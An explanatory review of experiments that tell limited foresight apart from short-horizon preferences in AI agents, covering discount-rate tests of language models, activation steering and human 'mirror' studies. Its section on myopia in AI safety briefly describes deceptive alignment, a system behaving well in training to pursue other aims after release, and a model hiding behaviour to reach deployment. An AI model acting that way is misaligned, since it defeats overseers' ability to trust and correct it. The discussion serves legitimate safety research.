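# Experiments that tell limited foresight from short-horizon preferences in AI agents

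## What is the difference between not seeing far ahead and not caring about the future?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, often many in a row, to bring about some result. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained first to continue text and then to carry out tasks. These agents write software, play games and handle budgets, and in all of these they face choices between a small gain now and a larger one later. An agent that keeps taking the small gain looks short-sighted, but an observer who sees only its choices cannot tell whether it failed to foresee the larger gain or foresaw it and cared too little about it.

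An agent with limited foresight cannot reliably work out what its action leads to beyond some point. An agent with a short-horizon preference can work out the later outcome but gives it little or no weight. For example, a chess beginner who takes a pawn without seeing that this will lose the queen four moves later has limited foresight. A borrower who knows exactly what a loan will cost next year, but takes it anyway to enjoy this weekend, has a short-horizon preference.

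### Two agents, one choice

Suppose time runs in steps, and an action a, together with whatever the agent plans to do afterwards, brings a reward r(0) at once, r(1) one step later, and so on up to r(n). Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, represents impatience with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. An agent with full lookahead, which sees every reward up to the last, gives the action the value

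V(a) = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … + γⁿ·r(n)

At γ = 1 the agent is perfectly patient. Now leave γ at 1 and cut the sum short instead. The number of future steps that an agent takes into account is its lookahead depth d, and a patient agent with depth d gives the action the value

V(a) = r(0) + r(1) + … + r(d)

Rewards after step d add nothing here, because the agent's calculation never reaches them.

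Suppose both agents can take 10 now or wait three steps for 30. An agent that sees all future rewards but has γ = 0.5 values the 30 at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 3.75, so it takes the 10, as would any such agent with γ below about 0.69. A patient agent with depth 2 also takes the 10, because it counts rewards only two steps ahead and the 30 arrives at step three.

If the experimenter now shows both agents that waiting yields a reward of 30 at the third step, the patient agent compares 30 with 10 and waits. The impatient agent had already counted the 30, so it still values waiting at 3.75 and takes the 10 again.

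An agent can also have both faults. With depth 2 and γ = 0.5, it overlooks the 30 at first and still turns it down after learning of it. So if an agent's choice doesn't change once it has taken the outcome into account, that is evidence of a short-horizon preference but not of good foresight. Both faults can also contribute to the same behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models a walker who discounts hyperbolically, which means that she gives disproportionate weight to nearby rewards and that her preferences can flip as a reward gets close. She takes a route past a donut store without predicting that she will want to stop when she gets near it. Her discounting explains why she stops, and her failure to predict what she would want explains why she took that route.

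### Why watching the agent is not enough

The two formulas coincide at the extreme. An agent with γ = 0 and an agent with d = 0 both count only r(0), so they act alike whenever nobody intervenes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) encountered this overlap with real models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had three language models play games of one to five rounds in which a player decides how much to give to a common pot or take from a shared resource. They then fitted a statistical model to the choices, with one parameter for discounting and another for the probability of planning only one step ahead. They point out that a low contribution could reflect little concern for the other player, limited planning or discounting of future benefits. Fitting all the parameters together improved predictions of held-out choices,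 but they say this does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

Observing more choices does not resolve this ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior never splits uniquely into a planning method and a set of wants. Favoring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. As Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) retell the core of the proof in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, any set of wants fits the observed behavior perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores those wants and always outputs that behavior.

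That planner is contrived, but more natural cases are also hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they misjudged the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains for agents that discount, in whatever form.

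All the experimental designs separate limited foresight from short-horizon preferences by changing one, holding the other fixed, and checking whether behavior changes. They assume that the agent decides in the same way before and after the change, and that the change affects only the cause it targets. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments and, in one version of their method, that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of those environments.

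Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, applied the principle to a language model that answers questions by moving from fact to fact through a network. They kept the model and the scoring of moves the same and varied only the planning method. When the agent picked whichever next move scored best, it often fell for what they call myopic traps, which are moves that look best immediately but lead to poor results later. It did so far less often when it simulated some way ahead before choosing. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. Because the scoring stayed fixed, a change in what the agent values cannot explain the improvement. However, the researchers imposed the rule of picking the best-scoring next move, so the experiment shows which failures lookahead corrects but not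 how far ahead a model looks when nobody imposes a rule.

Bringing the reward closer is a poor way to tell the two agents apart, because it helps both. If the 30 moves from the third step to the second, the patient agent with depth 2 sees it and waits. The agent with γ = 0.5 values it at 7.5 and still takes the 10, but at a delay of one step it values the 30 at 15 and waits too. The delay at which an agent switches doesn't identify the cause either. An agent with full lookahead and γ = 0.6 values the 30 at 6.48 after three steps and at 10.8 after two, so it switches at the same delay as the depth-2 agent.

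An agent that searches only a few steps ahead can act as if it saw further. Chess programs stop searching after some number of moves and then estimate how good the resulting position is. With such an estimate added to the end of the truncated sum, a depth-2 agent that has learned to rate the position after two steps of waiting at about 30 will wait, without simulating the third step. Success on a long task therefore does not prove long lookahead, and the same agent may fail in an unfamiliar setting where its estimates are bad.

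### Three things called a horizon

Part of the confusion comes from the word "horizon", which can mean either the number of steps an agent must reason through or calendar time. Current systems do worse as the number of steps grows. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model's correctness fell as the number of future actions it had to predict rose from one to three, even when it could see the results of earlier actions. But more steps don't always mean more calendar time. Valuing a bond that pays out in ten years can take one line of arithmetic, while a chess combination that is over in a minute may run twenty moves deep.

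The horizon can also be a boundary, the end of an episode. In training, an episode is one self-contained run at a task; for a chatbot the nearest equivalent is a conversation. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual setup for training language agents on tasks with checkable results, in which the reward comes only at the end of the episode and the discount factor γ is typically 1. The reward then isn't reduced for coming at the end of a long episode, and nothing that happens after the episode is included in the total. This training therefore doesn't directly push an agent toward impatience within a task or give it a direct reason to care about what follows.

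An agent's horizon can be short by one of these measures and long by another. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a model that wants reward in future episodes as well as the present one might still care only about the near future in calendar time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) adds to the confusion by using "planning horizon", which suggests a limit on planning, for the discount factor, which expresses a preference. The usage makes some sense, because at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away keeps less than a thousandth of its weight.

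### What "myopia" means in AI safety

"Myopia" is ambiguous in the same way. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* applies the word to an agent that looks only one step ahead, which is a limit on foresight. AI safety researchers more often use it to describe what an agent values. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, a "time-limited myopic" agent gives the future no weight (γ = 0 in the notation above). The post illustrates this with a button that brings +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent that wants reward should press it, even though it knows the −10 will follow.

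Safety researchers find such an agent attractive because deception often means giving up something now for something later. For example, a system might behave well in training only so that it can pursue other aims after release. An agent that does not care about what happens after release would ordinarily have no motive to do this. Some developers therefore try to build myopia in. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed one such method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It trains an agent to do well on each step alone and leaves judgments about the longer run to an overseer, who approves or disapproves of the step.

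*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of myopia. A cognitively myopic model doesn't think about the future, a value-myopic model places no value on it, and a consequence-blind model chooses without regard to any effects of its choice. The post argues that training a model to predict text does not make it cognitively myopic, because a model can better predict the next move in a chess game if it considers the reply. Both posts also warn that a myopic training goal may produce a model that is not myopic.

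An agent can also look patient when it cares only about the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button so that the −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is at. If the agent puts more than a 10 percent chance on being past step 1,000, the expected loss exceeds the +1, so it does not press the button.

### Other routes to the same choice

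An agent may see all three steps, care about them fully, and still take the 10 because it doubts that the 30 will arrive. Suppose a perfectly patient agent believes there is an even chance at each step that the offer lapses. The 30 then has a one-in-eight chance of surviving three steps, so its expected value is 3.75, the same figure the impatient agent reached. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) count this risk of never collecting as the most important source of discounting, ahead of plain impatience, and show that an agent facing a reward that grows more slowly behaves just like one that discounts faster. Experimenters could easily report a preference the agent doesn't have unless they make the payment certain and convince the agent that it is.

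The agent may also want something other than the reward on offer. A system whose training favored finishing quickly could take the 10 because that ends the task. This is hard to rule out by observation because, as *Open Problems with Myopia* notes, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal.

A language model may also seem impatient because it is imitating people, since many of those who wrote its training text were impatient. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model predicting power-seeking characters will produce power-seeking actions on the characters' behalf. By the same reasoning, a model could give the answer an impatient person would give even if the model does not discount the future itself.

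Plain error can also affect an agent's choices. Abels and colleagues allow for lapses, in which the model picks at random, and for a tendency to repeat the previous action. Repeating the trial exposes pure randomness fairly well. But forecasts that grow noisier with distance can produce what looks like steady discounting, as *Myopia and Discounting* argues.

### Why the cause matters

A stronger model, or more computation on the same model, may remove a limit on foresight. When Wang and colleagues added a lookahead procedure to the small model LLaMA-8B, it often outperformed the much larger GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning. More computation has no similar effect on the agent with γ = 0.5, which will only arrive at 3.75 faster.

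Developers who want a more far-sighted agent therefore need to know whether to improve its planning or its objective. The distinction matters more to those who rely on short-sightedness for safety. According to the LessWrong post, a model that wants reward only in the current episode has no reason to hide its behavior to reach deployment, while one that wants reward in later episodes does. Its author tentatively estimates a 55 percent chance that a near-future model that pursues reward will want it only in the current episode. If a model has behaved that way only because it could not plan further ahead, its successor may behave differently.

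## What does an agent choose when the delayed outcome is stated outright?

The most direct way to remove the need for foresight is to tell the agent the outcomes. In a stated-outcome test, the experimenter gives the size and date of every reward and asks the agent to choose, for example between 100 dollars today and 110 dollars in a year. The agent doesn't have to predict anything, so one that looks two steps ahead knows as much as one that looks twenty. If it still takes the smaller sum, the low weight it gives to later rewards is a more likely explanation than limited foresight.

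A patient answer is less informative. An agent that waits for the 110 dollars evidently gives the future some weight, but it might never have found the 110 dollars without being told about it.

Even when the delayed outcome is stated, the agent has to understand the question and compare sums that arrive at different times. A model that does this badly could look impatient, patient or erratic. A good experiment therefore includes a capability check, which separately tests whether the agent can do the reasoning that the main task needs.

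### From a choice to a discount rate

A single choice only puts a bound on how much an agent wants for waiting. An agent that prefers 100 dollars now to 103 dollars in a year wants more than 3 percent, but the choice doesn't show how much more. Experimenters therefore vary the later sum until they find the indifference point, the amount at which the agent values the two options equally.

Suppose an agent takes 100 dollars now over anything less than 106 dollars in a year and waits for anything more. To this agent, 106 dollars in a year is worth 100 dollars today, so its discount factor is γ = 100/106, or about 0.943 per year. That corresponds to an interest rate of 6 percent a year, or 5.8 percent with continuous compounding. In general, an agent that is indifferent between 100 dollars now and X dollars after T years has the continuously compounded rate

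r = ln(X/100) / T

An agent with a single γ has the same r at every delay. The agent in the example would want about 100.49 dollars after one month and 133.82 dollars after five years. If the measured rate changes with the delay, no single discount factor describes the agent.

### EconEvals and its capability check

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, ran this test on 16 language models released between May 2024 and November 2025, so today's leading models are not included. Each prompt told the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its reasoning. For the one-month delay, the later sum rose from $100.10 to $105 in ten-cent steps, and for the five-year delay, from $111 to $250 in one-dollar steps. The researchers repeated every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in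 half of the runs, in case a model favored whichever option came first.

A perfectly consistent model would take the cash below some amount and wait above it, but real models waver around the threshold. For each model, the researchers found the interest rate that best fit its choices, assuming a single clean switch from cash to waiting. They converted the remaining mismatch into a reliability score, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.80. Only the old Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 0.80.

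The table gives the implied annual interest rates of eight of the models, first over all delays together and then for three of the delays separately. The last column gives each model's score on the capability check.

| Model | All delays | One month | One year | Five years | Capability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 1.00 |
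| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.98 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.00 |

Over all delays, 14 of the 16 models have implied rates between 3.8 and 7.5 percent. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview exceed 11 percent. Even these rates are mild, and none of the models resembles an agent with γ near 0. At 11.4 percent, a reward one year away keeps about 89 percent of its weight. If each step in the choice between 10 now and 30 after three steps lasted a year, an agent with the highest rate in the table, 24.8 percent, would still value the 30 at more than 14 and wait.

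The capability check makes these numbers useful for telling the two causes apart. Fish and colleagues added one line to the prompt, saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual interest rate, continuously compounded. For every whole rate from 1 to 20 percent, they offered the two later amounts just below the correct threshold and the two just above it. At 7 percent, for example, $100 now is worth $107.25 in a year, so the model should take the cash when the later amount is $106 or $107 and wait when it is $108 or $109. Guessing would score about 0.5. All 15 models they checked scored at least 0.94. They did not check Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn it by then.

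Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied a rate almost perfectly when the researchers supplied one, but chose as if the rate were high when they left it open. Its 11 percent requirement therefore did not come from an inability to work out what a lower rate implies.

A model might be able to do this calculation when asked but not do it in the main test. In one of 20 runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose 100 dollars now over 105 dollars in a month, even though its explanation called the 5 percent return "mathematically a very high annualized interest rate." This is only one run, but choosing the earlier payment after identifying the return on waiting is the pattern that distinguishes a preference from a failure to calculate.

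The check covers only the arithmetic of discounting, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model could foresee a reward nobody had mentioned. Comparisons between companies' models also need some care, because the Claude models ran with extended thinking off, while the GPT-5 and recent Gemini models used their default reasoning settings.

### Does one discount factor fit?

An earlier experiment examined the shape of discounting as well as its strength. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and a sum from 500 to 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months. They estimated the indifference point for each delay, then compared an exponential curve, which has a single discount factor, with a hyperbolic one. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward n months away the weight 1/(1 + kn), where k is a constant, so the weight falls quickly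 at first and slowly later. With k = 0.05, a reward keeps about 95 percent of its weight after one month and 25 percent after 60 months. With an exponential discounter that starts equally fast, it keeps only about 5 percent after 60 months.

The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fit the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The shape of the curve alone cannot support that conclusion, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large discount parameter k gives distant rewards very little weight. The researchers also excluded models whose choices did not form a consistent curve. This removes incoherent answers, but it is a weaker safeguard than asking the model to apply a known rate.

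Later models do not all follow the same pattern. In *EconEvals*, GPT-4o's implied rate drops from 12.7 percent at one month to about 6 percent at the longer delays, as it would under hyperbolic discounting. GPT-5's rate stays between 4.7 and 5.4 percent at all four delays, which is close to exponential. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate drops most steeply. These results are only loosely comparable with those in *Utility Engineering*, which asked which state of the world the model would prefer, while *EconEvals* asked the model to choose for a user.

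Fish and colleagues suggest that the rate may also fall with longer delays because models allow for the trouble of switching to a later payment. Suppose an agent discounts at 5 percent a year and also wants one extra dollar for having to wait at all. Instead of 100 dollars now, it asks for 101.42 dollars after one month or 129.40 dollars after five years. These amounts look like rates of 17 percent and 5.2 percent a year. An experimenter who saw only these two rates could mistake the flat fee for hyperbolic discounting.

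*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found choices too disorderly to fit any discount curve. It varied the delay and the premium for waiting, with later sums of roughly 25 to 85 dollars. For most of the models, including several thinking variants, the probability of waiting did not rise with the premium and fall with the delay as discounting predicts. If a bigger reward makes a model no more willing to wait, a discount rate fitted to its choices does not measure its patience. The high reliability scores in EconEvals may be partly due to its prompt, which asked models to think the decision through, whereas *Sparks of Rationality* used a single neutral instruction to choose one option. A model with a stable discount rate under one prompt may not have one under another.

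### Changing the preference and leaving the ability alone

Most ways of separating the two causes keep the agent's preference fixed and change what the agent can work out. An experimenter can also make the agent more patient without changing its ability. In the choice between 10 now and 30 after three steps, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the present value of the 30 from 3.75 to about 21.9. An agent that sees the 30 will now wait for it, but an agent with a lookahead depth of 2 will take the 10 however patient it becomes.

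So if the agent's choice changes, that points to short-horizon preferences, and if it stays the same, that points to limited foresight. But if the manipulation also improves the agent's planning, either could explain a change.

The easiest manipulation is to tell the model how much to value the future. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them eight choices between an earlier and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier one, in one week, fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to return only the number of the question at which it first switched to waiting. A lower number means more patience, and the researchers converted these numbers into discount factors between 0.62 and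 0.95.

Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o discounted more when told to be future-oriented. Some models, such as grok-3, gave the same answer every time, and the small Llama model's answers were scattered.

Both models that shifted were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The format makes a simple choice harder, because the model has to compare eight pairs, find where its preference changes and report the position. Most of the other models had to do this without writing anything down first. GPT-4o may have misunderstood the instruction, as Mazyaki and colleagues believe, or it may have lost track of which end of the list was the patient one. Either way, its failure to shift does not show that its preference is fixed. Where the instruction did work, the model may only have followed it, as a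 person told to act patiently can do for the length of a questionnaire without becoming more patient.

Changing the model from the inside avoids some of these problems. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can compare the activations for short-term and long-term answers, find the direction in which they differ, and shift the activations in that direction while the model answers a new question. This method, called steering, needs no instruction, so a change in the model's answer can't simply be the result of following one.

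In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that produce its choices between sooner and later outcomes. One method was to replace a component's activations with those from a different prompt and measure how much the answer changed. Four methods located these parts in roughly the second half of the model's 36 layers. Steering the model toward the long term at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer over the short-term one by about 3.4. Steering it toward the short term made its free-form answers read like advice for handling an emergency.

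They also tested whether the model could use a stated deadline. They offered it 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told it to pick whichever brought the greatest benefit by a given deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could pay out in time. The model picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95 to 100 percent of these questions right. Because the model could not reliably use a stated deadline, its choices between dated options are weak evidence of its preferences, with or without steering.

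Strong steering also degraded the model's output. The same layers do more than set the model's patience. They also carry information, along a separate direction, about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its thinking switched off. They derived the steering direction from ordinary short-term and long-term answers, then tested it on money choices with delays from one hour to ten years. They measured how many times larger the later sum had to be than the immediate one for the model to be indifferent, averaged over the delays. Without steering, this ratio was 2.67. Strong steering toward the short term raised it to 8.34, and equally strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. Pushing the activations in a random direction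 had smaller effects with no consistent sign, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the result.

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether steering changed planning. On TravelPlanner, a set of 180 requests for travel itineraries, moderate steering toward the long term raised the share of commonsense checks that the model's plans passed. Steering toward the short term or very strongly toward the long term lowered it. Planning a trip within a budget does not require trading money now for money later, so a change in patience alone should have had little effect on the score. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that they have not shown that unrelated capabilities survive steering. They also note that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, so the steering direction may represent a general style of answering as well as patience.

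Ability therefore changed in the one experiment that measured it on a planning task. To check for this in future work, experimenters could give a model the existing EconEvals questions with a known interest rate, with and without steering, and use only steering strengths that don't change the score. A short planning task with no trade-off over time could be a second check. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steers representations of time in several models, but it measures the effect with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, so it doesn't show whether the models would choose differently.

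Experimenters have shifted agents' stated time preferences, sometimes by a large factor, but always in questions that described both options in full. To find out why an agent is short-sighted in a task where it must discover the later reward by itself, they would have to apply the same steering in that task.

### Other reasons to take the money now

Even a competent model with a stable discount rate may choose the earlier payment for reasons other than impatience. In EconEvals, the model chooses on behalf of a user the prompt doesn't describe. The reasons Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave for turning down the 105 dollars were that the user might need cash for an emergency, that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money, and that five dollars was not worth a month of keeping track of it. It called the immediate payment the defensive choice because the user's finances were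 unknown.

These reasons are distinct from impatience. The first and last concern the user's circumstances, the second is doubt that the reward will arrive, and the third is the effort of waiting. An experimenter could tell the agent that the money is guaranteed to arrive, that the user has ample savings, and that waiting takes no effort. If the implied rate then fell, the size of the drop would show how much of the apparent impatience came from these reasons.

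Fish and colleagues did vary the user's name, repeating the test on six models with 36 different names. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in implied rates. This suggests that the rates are not an accident of wording, but changing the name doesn't change the user's finances or who owns the money. Asking the same model to choose for a wealthy user, for a user in debt and for itself would be a much stronger test of the preference.

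Market interest rates are another possible explanation. If the user can earn 5 percent in a savings account, even a user who is happy to wait should take 100 dollars now over 103 dollars in a year, because the 100 dollars will have grown to 105 by then. A good adviser would start recommending the delayed payment at about 105 dollars, however patient the user is, and most of the models in EconEvals switch close to there. Their implied rates may be their estimates of what money earns. Advice that implies a rate of 11 percent could likewise be good for someone with credit card debt. Using rewards that the recipient cannot save, lend or borrow against would rule out this explanation, because taking them early earns no interest.

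A model may also be reproducing an experiment from its training text. Researchers have asked people to choose between money now and money later for decades, so that text is likely to contain both the questions and typical answers. In the 20-cent test, a DeepSeek model switched at the seventh question, where the choice was 14 cents in one week or 20 cents in four. Taken literally, this implies an interest rate of at least 500 percent a year. When asked how it knew its answer, the model wrote that it has no personal preferences and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the answer, but the implied rate is a hundred times higher than those in EconEvals, which makes it hard to interpret as a settled preference.

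Assigning a model a role also changes its answers. Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini became more patient when told they were a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. A model that can adopt either role might also be playing one when the prompt doesn't assign any.

Simple copying does not explain everything, though. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a 27-question survey that psychologists use to measure people's discounting, and fitted hyperbolic curves to the answers. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than human controls. Under the reported constants, 100 dollars due in 30 days is worth about 72 dollars now to a typical person and at least 87 to the models. A model that repeated the average human answer would have been closer to the human figure. The models could still be imitating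 someone more patient than average, such as a financial adviser.

### From stated choices to long tasks

The developer of an AI agent usually wants to know how it will behave over hundreds of steps, and its answers to questions about 100 dollars may not predict that. Fish and colleagues do not settle whether their implied interest rates apply in other settings, and they recommend using such scores mainly to rank models. They show that results from another of their tests, on efficiency and equality, are consistent with measures of political bias, but they offer no such evidence for their test of patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that all their experiments used a single exchange, although time preference matters most when an agent acts over many.

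Another problem is that the money questions measure discounting over months and years, while an agent at work faces delays of steps and minutes. If an agent discounted the rewards of its own task at 5 percent a year, a reward one hour away would lose less than 0.001 percent of its value. Discounting at that rate can't explain why a coding agent skips a test now and spends an hour repairing the damage later. Either the agent did not foresee the repair, or something else made skipping the test attractive, such as a preference for finishing in fewer steps. Questions about money next year would not detect that preference.

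## Can the reasoning be kept while the delay is removed?

Telling an agent the outcome of each option removes the need to plan but keeps the delay. An experimenter can instead keep the planning and remove the delay by making every option deliver its reward immediately. If the agent still chooses badly, impatience cannot be the reason. Economists have run such experiments on people, but for AI agents the design is still a proposal.

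### Fifty dollars, shrunk twelve times

An ordinary question about time preference asks what sum today is worth as much to a person as 50 dollars in 12 months. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, turned such questions into what they call atemporal mirrors. In the mirror, each month becomes a multiplication: the person values 50 dollars "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 percent each time, and the money arrives immediately. The correct value is

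50 × 0.96¹² = 30.64 dollars

Somebody who discounts the future at 4 percent a month has to do the same calculation to value 50 dollars in a year. But the experimenter doesn't know that person's discount rate, so if they prefer 20 dollars today to the delayed 50, they may have miscalculated or they may be very impatient. In the mirror, the experimenter has set the rate, so someone who prefers 20 dollars to the shrunken 50 loses 10.64 dollars. Both payments are immediate and certain, so no attitude to waiting or risk could justify the choice.

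The same reasoning applies to the shape of discounting. A mirror has a single discount factor built in, so the correct answers lie on an exponential curve. If people's answers follow a hyperbolic curve instead, mistakes must have caused the difference.

### What people did with the mirrors

Enke and colleagues gave 500 people 18 problems in both versions, in random order. Each problem was a list of choices between a fixed later payment of 40 to 52 dollars and an immediate one that fell by 2 dollars with each row. The row where a person switched gave their indifference point. The longest delay was seven years, or 84 shrinkings in the mirror version. Participants could earn real money from their mirror choices, but the delayed payments were hypothetical, which made delays of seven years possible and let the researchers tell participants to assume no risk of non-payment.

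To compare the shapes, the researchers used only the version each person saw first, which left 254 people with delays and 246 with mirrors. They calculated a yearly discount from each answer, meaning the share of its value that a payment appears to lose per year. In both groups, the discount was very high over short intervals and fell as the interval grew. It fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay and by 4.8 points for each additional 12 shrinkings in the mirrors, so most of the hyperbolic pattern appeared even when nobody had to wait. (The regression table in the 2024 manuscript has slightly different figures, 5.76 and 5.14.)

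Mistakes can produce this pattern if people respond too little to the number of steps. In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2022) model an answer as a mixture of the correct value and a default that the person would give without thinking. Suppose the correct value has a weight of 70 percent and the default is half the payment. For 50 dollars shrunk once, the person says 41.10 dollars instead of 48. For 50 dollars shrunk 84 times, they say 8.63 dollars instead of 1.62. An economist who read these answers as discounting would infer an annual loss of about 90 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second, although the true figure is 39 percent in both.

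Economists often summarize such data with a second parameter, β, which multiplies the value of every future reward once, however far away it is. A β below 1 indicates present bias, a special attachment to immediate rewards. When Enke and colleagues fitted this model to the mirrors, they recovered the discount factor they had set, 0.96, and a β of 0.85. Present bias can't explain that β, because the mirrors involve no delay, though a value that low would normally count as strong evidence of it. The same method gave a β of 0.77 for the delayed payments.

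People who undervalued a mirror also tended to put a low value on the matching delayed payment. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers removed differences between problems, about as high as the correlation between a person's answers to identical money questions asked several months apart.

In a further experiment, the researchers made the calculation harder for 302 other people. About half saw the payments as algebra, with 40 dollars written as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". The rest saw the dates in a similar form. These people were less sure of their answers and contradicted themselves more often when they saw the same problem twice. Their yearly discount fell by 8.8 points per year of delay, compared with 6.9 points among people who saw plain numbers. They also had only 25 seconds for each list, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algebra from the effect of the time limit,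 though either would interfere with calculation.

The mirrors explain why measured impatience falls with the length of the delay, but they don't show how patient people are or that people are indifferent to waiting. The experimenters chose 4 percent because it matched the average monthly discount in their delayed-payment data, so the overall level of discounting was bound to look similar in the two versions. A person may still discount at 4 percent a month and make mistakes around that rate.

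### Moving both payments

An older design gets around the calculation errors in another way. The experimenter first asks what sum today is worth as much as 50 dollars in six months, and then what sum in six months is worth as much as 50 dollars in twelve. The second question adds a front-end delay by moving both payments six months later. The gap between the payments is still six months, so an agent with a single discount factor gives the same answer to both questions. An agent that gives extra weight to immediate rewards names a smaller sum in the first question than in the second.

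When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months later, the yearly discount fell by 4.2 points, as present bias predicts. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by 3.8 points. Calculation errors therefore don't create this front-end delay effect, and may partly hide it. These errors make people respond too little to the length of a delay, but they have little effect on this comparison because the length is the same in both questions. Enke and Graeber preregistered the prediction that people's uncertainty about their own answers would be unrelated to the front-end delay effect, and the two were unrelated.

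Errors can still mask present bias. The front-end delay effect disappeared among the people who saw algebra, so if an agent makes many mistakes, a missing effect is weak evidence that it has no present bias.

Two further checks can detect errors without a mirror. The first is to ask about a year in one question and then as two half-years. If an agent's discount depends only on the date of each payment, whether exponentially or hyperbolically, the discount factors for the two halves must multiply to the factor for the whole year. People discounted more when the interval was split in two, by about 8 points with delays and 10 with mirrors. The second check comes from a theoretical model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024). Instead of naming a sum, the person names the delay at which a later payment is worth a given sum now. The model predicts that the errors then reverse, so that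 people overvalue payments in the near future and undervalue distant ones, whereas a stable preference would be the same under either question.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

The mirror method is disputed, mostly because of its earlier use on risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars, with riskless mirrors, such as 10 percent of 25 dollars for certain. People valued the two similarly, and Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity.

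Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalyzed the data and found that 75 percent of the participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and valued the lotteries as earlier research on risk would predict. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the original pattern persists in this group's mean valuations, and that the median summarizes these data poorly.

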